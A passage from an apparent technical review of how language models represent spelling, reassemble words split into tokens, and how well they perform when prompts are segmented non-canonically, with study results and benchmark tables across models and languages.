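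Liao and Shi also measured how far token boundaries lie from syllable boundaries. The greater the distance, the less the hidden states revealed about a word's sound. Separating the letters with slashes made rhymes easier to detect. How the tokenizer splits a word therefore affects what a model represents about it, even when the property belongs to the whole word. If a model were completely invariant to segmentation, different segmentations of the same word would not have this effect. The slashes are an imperfect test of invariance because they also change the text.

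### Where the knowledge comes from

Kaushal and Mahowald found that common tokens in GPT-J were no easier to probe for spelling than rare ones, which were if anything slightly easier. If models learned spellings mainly from words that people had typed out letter by letter, the most common tokens should have been the easiest. Kaushal and Mahowald then tested two other explanations for how models learn spellings.

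The first was grammar. They trained probes to predict a token's letters from its likely part of speech and whether it was a name, without using the token's embedding directly. The better version scored 61.2, against 49.7 for the control. It did best on s and y, which often mark plurals and adverbs. Grammar therefore gives some clues, but far too few to explain GPT-J's results.

The second explanation was the variety of ways in which words like "dictionary" are split into tokens. To test it, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on the same text several times, each time splitting a different share of the words at random into other valid tokens. The letter probe scored 63.2 with no random splits, 66.0 when 5% of words were split and 62.3 when half were. More variety helped at first, but in a small corpus it also left fewer examples of each token. The gain is small, and these vectors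 are much simpler than a language model. *StochasTok* reports that language models also learned more about spelling when tokens were split at random during pretraining.

Cosma and colleagues studied how long it takes to learn letters when almost none of these clues are available. They made up vocabularies of random four-, six- or eight-letter strings and trained small models on 19 tasks. Twelve of the tasks involved letters, for example deleting every r or reversing a sentence. Any altered word appeared only as single characters, so the models could learn a token's letters only by training on the tasks.

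With four-letter tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192, a model with 10 million parameters had not learned the letter tasks after 750,000 training steps. A model with 45 million parameters needed 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million needed 81,000. Doubling the vocabulary raised the last two figures to 260,000 and 110,000. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens with K letters each, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to

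√(|V| · K).

In Cosma and colleagues' experiments, the ability appeared late and suddenly. Sato and Sasano saw a smoother rise when they trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, on ordinary web text. Their letter probe scored 61.4% at the first checkpoint and 66.7% at the last. The two results are compatible because Cosma and colleagues gave credit only for a perfect answer, and a model that knows most of the letters in a sentence will still fail to reverse it. The smoother rise also suggests that real text contains clues that the artificial tasks left out.

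The merge order itself is one of these clues. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter of the training text with a random one, which removed all spelling conventions and any link between letters and meaning. The probe on the resulting model scored 50.0%, exactly chance, when each word was a single token, but 58.2% when BPE split the words into pieces.

They then designed a tokenizer whose tokens were every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space, and shuffled the order of its merge rules. A model trained on random letters split by this tokenizer scored 62.4%. Finally, they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space. This erased the traces of the merge rules, and the score fell to 50.1%.

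The clue works like the cut in T|hing. Suppose one token ends in b and the next begins with xy. For the tokenizer to cut between b and x, the rule x + y must usually come before b + x in the list. Tokens that begin with x therefore tend to follow letters that x merges with late or not at all. They share this pattern whatever their other letters are, so a model that learns it has learned something that distinguishes them from other tokens. Sato and Sasano confirmed that cuts separated letter pairs with late rules more often than pairs with early rules.

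The probe's scores at different letter positions fit this explanation. In three-letter tokens that start with a space, it scored 49.8% on the first letter, 54.4% on the second and 90.6% on the third. The designed tokenizer always starts by joining the space and the first letter, so the first letter doesn't affect where it cuts the text, while the third letter is right next to a cut.

The merge rules seem to matter in real English too. Sato and Sasano compared BPE with a tokenizer that cuts words into blocks of three letters. For short tokens at the start of a word, the probe scored 75.3% with BPE and 50.1% with the fixed blocks. They attribute the whole difference to merge rules, but some of it may come from the tokenizers' different vocabularies.

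These experiments show that a small model can learn some consequences of the merge order from tokenized text, but not that it encodes the merge list itself. Regularities between neighbouring tokens are enough to produce the effect. The probe measured only whether the model had learned the letters in its tokens, so it cannot test whether the model can work out from the letters where to split a word, as it would need to do to prefer T|hing to Th|ing.

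## How a model reassembles words from fragments

Even ordinary text reaches a model partly in fragments. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern", with the space before it, into ␣n|ort|he|astern. None of these tokens means north or east, and "he" joins the last letter of "north" to the first letter of "eastern". Researchers use the term "detokenization" for the step that turns such pieces into a usable word.

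Detokenization differs from merging because the tokenizer has already applied every rule that fits. In canonical text, a model therefore joins only pieces that the tokenizer left apart. Ordinary training gives it constant practice in building words from canonical tokens, but none in assembling those tokens from smaller pieces. A model that handles T|h|i|n|g might rebuild the tokens T and hing, or it might rely on its practice with words and go straight to "Thing" without forming hing.

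### From pieces to a word

In each layer of a language model, attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model therefore cannot combine all of a word's pieces before the position of the last one.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama 2 7B. They took English words that are single tokens, split each one in two, and ran the model on both versions. In the second-to-last layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the hidden state for the whole token. The more similar the two vectors are, the better the model has put the word back together. For the 20% of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared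 with 24% for the lowest 20%.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible. The model reassembles po|or well and err|or badly, although the second piece is the same. Using activation patching, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, because numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. In ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same operation closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. This attention step therefore matters much more for combining the pieces of a word than for combining neighbouring words.

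Other pairs, such as fo|lder (which works) and fo|od (which doesn't), shared their first piece. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the first piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the piece already there.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to reassemble, but not many more. The last position had most of the information it needed by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, with the middle pieces passing information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on relative distances, and five to ten in models such as GPT-2, which learn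 a separate vector for each position.

This method needs a single token for comparison, so it doesn't work on words that the tokenizer itself splits. For those, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in the same Llama 2 model on 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece attended to the first much more strongly than single-token words attended to the token before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended to the first piece less. The timing is similar to what Busigin and Pinter found for artificial splits.

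Some of the preference for related pieces can be seen in a model's weights without running it on any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025) calculated how strongly each token in the smallest GPT-2 attracts first-layer attention from each other token, ignoring position. In one attention head (one of twelve units working in parallel in that layer), the token iens attends strongly to ␣sap and Al, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The head's preferences also separated frequent token pairs from the rest with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

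The same head connects ␣Jackson with ␣Peter, ␣Jesse and ␣Michael. No merge rule could join these names across the space between them. The head seems to have learned which tokens often occur together in canonical text, and the tokenizer by definition keeps those tokens separate. Kamoda and colleagues compared its preferences only with pair frequencies, so they did not test whether any head also reflects the merge list.

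### The inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues argue that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first tested whether Llama 2 distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens each and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labelled the hidden state at the last token by comparing it with its four nearest neighbours. Its accuracy peaked at 89%, at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words it reached only 61%, so its success depended on the word being complete.

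A merge list could not distinguish words from nonwords, because its rules apply to both. The classifier did even better on a published set of plausible invented words than on shuffled tokens. The tokenizer presumably cut the invented words in the usual way, so this result suggests that the classifier was not just detecting sequences the tokenizer would never produce, which shuffling might create.

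Kaplan and colleagues randomly split single-token words into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and kept the preceding 100 tokens as context. At each layer, they checked which token's input embedding was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, the original word was the closest match in at least one layer.

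Layer 15 is much later than the layers that Busigin and Pinter identified, but the methods measure different things. Patching shows when the last position has received enough information to produce the word later, while the embedding comparison shows when the hidden state resembles the word's embedding.

Misspelled words gave a similar but weaker pattern. For example, dropping a letter from "development" gives "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into de|vel|oment. The hidden state at the last token matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, and it matched in at least one layer for 66% of the words. Merge rules cannot explain this correction, because de|vel|oment is already the canonical segmentation of "develoment" and the rules allow no further merges.

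Words that the tokenizer always splits have no single embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. If the model wrote out every token of the original word, that single vector must have identified the whole word. This worked for 64% of the words at the best layer and for 77.4% in at least one layer. The remaining 22.6% were not recovered from any layer, so the model's lexicon, if it has one, is incomplete.

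They also tested whether the feed-forward networks supply the whole word. They split words such as "eating" into eat|ing, found the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, and set them to zero. This affected only about 5% of the layers, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. In a second test, the model had to name the capitals of countries whose names were split in two. It was right 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after targeted ones. Targeted removals lowered accuracy much more than random ones, so the model uses the reassembled word to answer.

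In the lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues describe, several vectors combine to form a word, and the same word may be stored in more than one layer. This differs from a list of entries that the model looks up one at a time, which the word "lexicon" may suggest. Busigin and Pinter's results are also evidence against a simple lookup. When they scaled the output of layer 1's feed-forward network from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no sudden jump.

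Models also form units smaller than words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repetition method to parts of words in several languages. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L|ay|la. They could read "Lay" from the hidden state at the second piece in the first layer, before the full name appeared at the last piece in the fifth layer. The tokenizer never joins L and ay in this word. The model also builds increasingly long prefixes from left to right, as expected from its forward-only attention, whereas BPE applies merges in the order of its list.

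Reassembly can also succeed for one split of a word and fail for another. Llama 2 predicts nearly the same continuations after ad|vanced as after the single token "advanced". But after advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the d began "draft" or "diet". Similarly, it predicts "ights" after show|n and "ation" after media|n. In these three cases the first piece is a complete word, which may lead the model to treat the next letter as the start of a new one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because corpo|r, a split of the token "corpor", also fails, and "corpo" is not a complete word.

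These failures are direct evidence that the model does not fully canonicalize its input. If it did, it would reach the same state after ad|vanced and advance|d.

### What happens to the pieces

If a model replaces the pieces of a word with a representation of the whole, its hidden states might stop encoding which pieces were in the input. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained probes to identify a token, each of the three tokens before it and the token after it from the hidden state at that token's position. They did this for every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 428,000 tokens of varied text.

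Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on short factual prompts about people, places and works that the model completed correctly. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy in identifying that token and the ones before it dropped quickly across the early layers. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. The last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia showed the same pattern as the last tokens of names. The researchers call this drop token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model forming a unit of meaning.

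Erasure could contribute to segmentation invariance, because later layers that use only the last position of a word would have less information about how the tokenizer split it. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. The word's earlier tokens also did not show the effect, so later layers can still get information about the pieces from those positions.

A related finding suggests that models use information about both individual tokens and whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads that copy earlier text token by token, working in parallel with others that copy its meaning. The heads that copy meaning attend to the ends of multi-token words, where information about the whole word is more likely to be.

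Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list a model's units. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, they defined the score

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n),

where the sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over the offsets i = −1 and i = −2. Here δ(t, i) is how much the probe's probability for the correct token at position t + i drops between layer 1 and layer 9. The sign is plus if that token lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies before it. A sequence thus scores highly if the model seems to lose its own tokens but not the earlier ones. For "Calgary", which arrives as ␣Cal|g|ary, the full word should beat g|ary, because the shorter sequence is penalized for the loss of ␣Cal.

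Dividing 500 Wikipedia articles into segments with the score produced about 1,800 recurring multi-token sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were words or named entities, and about 900 for Llama 3, of which only 5% were. The method also missed over 98% of the multi-token words and entities in the text. The score is therefore a poor way to list a model's vocabulary, though the erasure was clear in both models. Some high-scoring sequences, such as "lower case", contain a space, so here too the units include strings that merge rules could not build.

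### Recovering words from single characters

The studies so far mostly split words into a few pieces. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models whole questions split into single characters to see whether the models rebuilt the canonical tokens internally. The questions came from four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

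To find out, they compared the hidden state h at each character with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If W is the matrix of these embeddings, then

p = softmax(W h)

gives each token a probability, and they kept the five most probable tokens at each position. Let T be the set of distinct canonical tokens in the text, and P the set of all tokens that appear among the top five anywhere in it. The recovery score for a layer is

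R = |T ∩ P| / |T|,

the share of the canonical tokens that turn up somewhere. The table gives the range over the four tests, using the best layer for each model and test:

| Model | Highest recovery score (%) | Accuracy lost with single characters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4 | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2 | 30.8–35.8 |

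Gemma and Llama fit a simple account in which models that recover more tokens lose less accuracy. Gemma recovers nearly all the tokens in its early layers and loses little accuracy. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early on and most of the rest only in its middle and late layers, which may be too late to help it answer the question.

Qwen fits this account less easily. It loses about as little accuracy as Gemma, but its score never rises much above 55, partly because it does badly on long tokens. It scored 0.86 on tokens of two characters but 0.39 on those of five or more, while Llama's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.72. Qwen may also represent the words in a form that doesn't resemble their input embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues had much the same problem with multi-token words, which have no embedding to resemble, and needed a different method for them.

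Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in four more models. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens in the early layers and lost less accuracy. But Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points on the easier science test, compared with 2.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, even though their recovery patterns were broadly similar. So the recovery score is not enough to predict how well a model from another family will read single characters.

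### Does the model need the recovered words?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the recovered tokens by removing them and measuring the effect on accuracy. For each canonical token, they took its output embedding w, the vector that the model uses to score that token as a prediction. At each of the token's characters, they then replaced the hidden state h with

h − ⟨h, w⟩ w,

where ⟨h, w⟩ is the dot product. If w has length one, this removes exactly the part of h that points in the token's direction. They began at a chosen layer and repeated the removal in every layer after it.

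Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers, even though only about a quarter of the tokens in Llama were recoverable there. Accuracy hardly fell when the removal began late, after most of the tokens had become recoverable. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the words recovered early and that those recovered later are largely redundant.

The experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than it could. Starting the removal earlier also means removing a direction from more layers, which might do more damage whichever direction is removed. The researchers report no comparison with random directions or with the directions of unrelated words. They also measured recovery with input embeddings but removed output embeddings, and the two are separate sets of vectors in Qwen2.5-7B. Kaplan and colleagues' removal of feed-forward outputs is better evidence on this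 point because it included a random control.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the models combine characters. They blocked only the attention among the characters of each canonical token. Blocking it from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers reduced accuracy much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's experiments, in which attention also played an early role.

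Blocking attention in this way might simply damage the model in general, so they looked more closely at the question "What is the capital of France?", written in single characters. Normally the model gave "Paris" a probability of over 99.9%. When they blocked attention only among the letters of "France", this fell to 18%, followed by Rome at 17%, Berlin at 12% and Madrid at 7%. The top answers were still capital cities, but the model had mostly lost track of the country. This is a single example, but it is hard to explain as general damage.

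### Words or merges?

These results could reflect word recognition rather than internal use of the tokenizer's merges. When the input is a string of characters, the hidden states come to resemble the canonical tokens, which are the ones the tokenizer would have produced. In short English questions, however, most canonical tokens are whole words. In Yang and colleagues' example, "What is natural gas?", they are probably the four words and the question mark. A model that recognized the words but encoded nothing about merge order would get the same recovery score as one that had rebuilt the tokenizer's output.

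The score also makes it easy to count a token as recovered. The question about natural gas has 20 characters, so five guesses at each position give up to 100 guesses for about five tokens. One of those tokens, the question mark, is already in the character-level input. Yang and colleagues addressed part of this problem by counting a token only if it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the patterns across layers and models stayed the same. The patterns also held when they varied the number of guesses from 1 to 20, so recovery is not an artifact of pooling positions or choosing five guesses.

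Neither check penalizes wrong tokens. For T|h|i|n|g, where the canonical tokens are T and hing, both versions of the score would count hing as recovered if it ranked fifth at the final g, even if ing ranked first. The recovery score only measures whether the canonical token is present, but a test of merge knowledge has to measure whether the model prefers that token to the alternatives.

The attention experiment has a similar limit, because the researchers used the tokenizer to decide which characters belonged together. They did not compare these groups with groups of the same size cut in other places. Blocking attention among the letters of "France" shows that the model relies on combining those letters, but "France" is both a token and a word, so the result would be the same if the model grouped letters only by word.

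Yang and colleagues checked that recovery is not limited to single characters. When they split the canonical tokens at random into larger pieces, the curves looked much the same. But the targets were still mainly words from English questions. They suggest that models work with lexical units that are not strictly tied to the tokenizer's boundaries, which is compatible with a word lexicon.

The other studies are more direct evidence for a lexicon. Models correct misspellings that the merge rules would not correct, assemble words that have no token of their own, and connect the parts of names across spaces. Word recovery does not require knowledge of the merge rules, but these findings do not rule out such knowledge, because a model could have a lexicon and also encode some of the rules. Sato and Sasano's small models did pick up traces of merge order from tokenized text.

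A better test would use strings whose canonical tokens do not look like words. For "northeastern" in Llama 2, researchers could supply single characters and check whether the hidden states resemble "ort" and "astern" or more word-like pieces such as "north" and "eastern". The word-like pieces would have to be in the vocabulary and about as common as the canonical tokens, since a model might favour a familiar token regardless of the merge rules. Researchers should make each comparison at or after the last letter of the canonical token.

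The test would also need invented strings, because a model may have memorized how the tokenizer cuts real words. These should include pairs that end in the same letters but have different canonical cuts. If hing became more prominent only in the strings where the tokenizer produces it, a preference for common endings could not explain the result. Another control would be to run the same strings through two models with different tokenizers, since each model should favour its own tokenizer's pieces. Researchers could also repeat the attention experiment with the wrong groups, for example by comparing the effects of blocking attention within hing and within ing.

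The only evidence so far is an indirect hint from models' behaviour. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covered 27 languages and found that models were more sensitive to unusual segmentations in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces. We would expect this if models rely on recognizing words, but models have also usually seen less text in those languages, which could explain the result too.

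## How well models read text cut in other ways

Models can often rebuild words from fragments, but they may still answer questions less well when prompts are split this way. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss in three open models, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which have had further training in answering requests. It tested each model on 20 standard benchmarks three times, with prompts segmented canonically, randomly, and into single characters. The text of the prompts stayed the same, and the models wrote their answers as usual.

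### Twenty English benchmarks

To make a random segmentation, Zheng and colleagues split each canonical token into smaller tokens, with every possible split equally likely. Their method uses the count N(i) of ways to segment a string from position i onwards. At each position, it picks the next piece t with probability

N(i + |t|) / N(i).

If the token abc can be split using a, b, c, ab and bc, there are four possible results: abc, ab|c, a|bc and a|b|c. Two of the four begin with a, so the method picks a first with probability 1/2, then chooses equally between b|c and bc. Each of the four results therefore has probability 1/4.

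This scheme can add cuts but cannot remove any. It could turn T|hing into T|h|ing but not into Th|ing, which would require removing the cut after the T. Splitting into single characters also keeps every canonical cut. The main results therefore show how well models read text with extra cuts, not text whose cuts have moved.

Retention is the share of its usual score that a model keeps. The table gives the average retention in percent:

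| Model | Random: multiple choice | Random: short answer | Random: all | Characters: multiple choice | Characters: short answer | Characters: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.4 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.2 | 75.4 | 73.1 | 59.2 | 65.4 | 62.0 |

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The next table gives scores with canonical, random and single-character prompts, in that order. ARC-Easy tests school science, HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most natural continuation of a text, and Winograd tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to. In the other three, the model writes its own answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or questions about a passage (DROP).

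| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 94.4 / 92.2 / 90.8 | 91.3 / 78.7 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 48.4 / 36.4 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 / 73.4 / 72.2 | 68.6 / 54.4 / 45.2 | 68.0 / 41.2 / 28.2 |
| Winograd | 72.4 / 55.6 / 45.8 | 74.4 / 65.0 / 61.4 | 72.4 / 63.8 / 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 / 69.0 / 66.2 | 76.6 / 66.8 / 63.0 | 70.0 / 47.8 / 35.2 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 / 81.2 / 78.8 | 82.0 / 70.3 / 66.0 | 73.9 / 50.8 / 38.1 |
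| DROP | 88.2 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 88.8 / 88.2 / 83.8 | 77.0 / 71.4 / 69.4 |

Retention overstates performance on multiple-choice tests because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. HellaSwag has four options, so OLMo's score of 28.2 is barely above the 25 expected from guessing, yet it counts as 41% retention. Qwen's 63% retention on Winograd, which has two options, corresponds to a score of 45.8, below the 50 expected from guessing. On ARC-Easy, OLMo keeps 43% of its score but only 19% of its margin over guessing. Correcting for guessing matters much less for Qwen, which usually stays far above chance.

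Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust, since the three models rank the same way on ordinary accuracy and on retention. Three models is a small sample, but Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, saw a similar tendency in several model families, although models also solved some problems with re-segmented prompts that they missed with canonical ones. Ordinary accuracy doesn't fully explain robustness, however. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B scored 76.6 on the harder ARC test with canonical prompts, almost the same as the 76.2 that Zheng and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. When prompts were split into single characters, the smaller model lost 33.8 points and the larger one 22.4. The two studies' set-ups may differ, since their canonical scores for Qwen on this test are five points apart,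 but the two Llama models' losses differ by more than twice that.

Benchmark scores are not the only thing affected: safety training also carries over imperfectly to unusual segmentations.

### Finer cuts and longer prompts

Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they cut the prompts. They used BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with probability p, and set p to values from 0.1 to 0.9. A higher p leaves more small pieces. They then grouped the results by length ratio, the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number in its canonical segmentation.

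Retention generally fell as the length ratio rose. Averaged over tasks, the decline was statistically significant on Kendall's test (p = 0.003). This test checks only whether one quantity tends to fall as the other rises, so it does not show that each extra cut reduces retention by the same amount.

The decline also has more than one possible cause, because a higher p produces more cuts, more misplaced cuts and longer prompts. Unlike the random splits, BPE-dropout can move cuts. If the encoder skips h + ing while encoding "Thing", it can then apply T + h, which gives Th|ing.

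Ghosh and Jyothi tried to separate the effect of a segmentation's length from that of where its cuts fall. On a multilingual version of ARC, they used only non-canonical segmentations whose length was within 5% of the canonical one. With segmentations up to 5% longer, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 87.9 in English, rose slightly in French, and fell from 78.9 to 71.1 in Hungarian. They conclude that most of the performance gap persists even when length hardly changes.

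Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, that moving cuts does some harm by itself, at least in some languages. The average loss over the 24 languages in this comparison is 2.8 points. The scores appear to belong to Qwen3-8B, which lost about 6.5 points on the same test when the segmentations could be any length, so less than half of the loss remains. The comparison can't show how much of the rest of that loss is due to length, because a segmentation of nearly canonical length probably also keeps most of the canonical tokens, which gives the model fewer unfamiliar pieces. A cleaner experiment would change the same number of tokens each time and vary only the length of the prompt.

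### Languages other than English

Ghosh and Jyothi's main experiment covered 27 languages and six tasks. They drew random segmentations from all those the vocabulary allows, so a text could be cut in different places as well as into more pieces, and they averaged the results over five draws. They report losses as a percentage of the score with canonical segmentation. With random segmentation, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

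Llama and Qwen had almost the same average score with canonical prompts, 63.9 and 64.7, but Llama lost about twice as much when the prompts were segmented randomly. Gemma had the highest canonical score but lost more than Qwen when the prompts were split into single characters. Larger models can also tolerate random segmentation better without scoring higher on canonical prompts. On school mathematics problems, three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 44 and 46 with canonical prompts, but their losses with random segmentation were 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%.

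Splitting text more finely generally lowered scores in other languages too, but at different rates. On the multilingual ARC test, Qwen3-8B's scores stayed fairly stable in English, French, Portuguese and Russian, and fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Llama's scores fell steeply even in German, French and Portuguese. Under moderate splitting, Gemma lost little accuracy in English, Spanish and Russian but a lot in Swedish, Croatian and Basque.

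Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fertility, the number of tokens a language needs per word. Tokenizers learn their merges mostly from well-represented languages, so they cut words in other languages into more pieces. According to earlier work cited in *The African Language Tax* (2026), the same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

To test the link, they used logistic regression to estimate the odds that the model answered a question correctly with non-canonical tokens. The predictors were whether it had answered correctly with canonical tokens and how many canonical tokens per word the question needed. The coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11 in English, −0.97 in Chinese, −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque. If the canonical result is the same, one more token per word therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by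 about 0.33 (e^(−1.11)) in English and about 0.87 in Basque.

This is fairly weak evidence for a difference between languages. The regressions compare questions within each language, and the effect is small in two of the four languages. Questions with more tokens per word may also contain rarer words, which would make them harder to read however they are segmented.

The link also doesn't hold for the languages that the tokenizer splits most. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of their main comparison, including Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters. In Gujarati, Qwen's accuracy on the ARC test was 54.3 with canonical prompts, 52.6 with random ones and 52.8 with single characters. Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8 with canonical prompts to 56.6 with random ones and 50.3 with single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has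 about ten possible segmentations under Qwen's vocabulary and around 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Qwen loses little accuracy because splitting the text further hardly changes its input.

Something similar may help with Chinese, where many tokens are already short. When Zheng and colleagues split Chinese prompts into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 on a general knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics.

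Fertility is also an unreliable predictor of how well models handle ordinary prompts in a given language. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with fertility across 16 languages for each of 50 combinations of model and subject. Fertility explained from none to 52% of the variation in accuracy, and less than 10% in 14 of the combinations.

Unusual segmentation also affects tasks where the model generates no text. Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether a sentence's final hidden state was more similar to that of its translation than to those of other sentences in the same target language. Random and single-character segmentations lowered accuracy in all three models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were fairly robust, and Thai was the most sensitive. The largest drops were in well-resourced European languages, some of which had been among the most stable on the ARC test. These languages also started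 with the highest scores, so they had the most room to fall.

### Written answers and multiple choice

The two studies seem to disagree about which kind of task is affected more. Zheng and colleagues found higher retention on short-answer tasks for all three models, while Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks were generally more sensitive.

Much of this disagreement comes from guessing. All four of Ghosh and Jyothi's multiple-choice tasks have four options, so a model that understood nothing could still score about 25, while its score on a short-answer task could fall to zero. This limits the percentage that a model can lose on multiple choice. The last column below removes the 25 points from the average scores before working out the loss from random segmentation:

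| Model | Short answer: loss (%) | Multiple choice: loss (%) | Multiple choice: loss of margin over guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 23 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 9 | 14 |

After the correction, Llama and Gemma lose more on multiple choice than on the other format, while Qwen loses nearly the same on both. When text is split into single characters, Gemma loses more on multiple choice even before the correction. The same correction would widen the gap that Zheng and colleagues found, so the studies mostly agree. The correction is approximate, because a model that fails to name any option scores lower than one that guesses.

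The choice of tasks also affects the results. Ghosh and Jyothi used only two short-answer tasks, school mathematics and finding an answer in a passage. Zheng and colleagues used nine, and their models did worse on GSM8K, the English mathematics test, than on the short-answer tasks on average. With random segmentation, Qwen kept 93.0% of its GSM8K score, Llama 85.7% and OLMo 68.7%, about the same as each model's multiple-choice average. Llama's loss on school mathematics was about 14% in English and about 28% across Ghosh and Jyothi's languages, a much bigger difference than on the multiple-choice tests. Writing out a solution may be especially hard when the model has to read fragments of a language it knows less well.

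Zheng and colleagues suggest that written answers hold up better in English because models nearly always write canonical tokens, however the prompt is segmented. As an answer grows, the model can rely more on its own recent text, which is in the familiar form. In their multiple-choice tests, they instructed the model to return only the answer, so it had no such text to rely on.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) found that even with ordinary prompts, multiple-choice accuracy can depend on how the answer letter is tokenized. The study counted the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, and compared letter tokens that included a space with ones that did not. This choice changed accuracy by up to 11%, and from 61.5 to 63.9 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. When the model reasoned step by step first, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

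Some of the accuracy lost on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from trouble with the answer format rather than the question. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with eight billion parameters ten solved examples in canonical tokens before each question, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, random segmentation of the question lowered accuracy only from 81.4% to 79.5%. In Zheng and colleagues' test, Llama's accuracy on PIQA fell from 84.0% to 71.4%. The studies may have used different versions of Llama and cut the text differently, so the answer format is only one possible reason for the larger drop.

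Qwen3-4B, the smallest model Ghosh and Jyothi tested, often ignored the instruction to answer with a letter and scored 25.9 on their version of MMLU with canonically tokenized prompts. Its score rose by 27% with random segmentation, which is very unlikely to mean that it understood the questions better.

### When another segmentation works better

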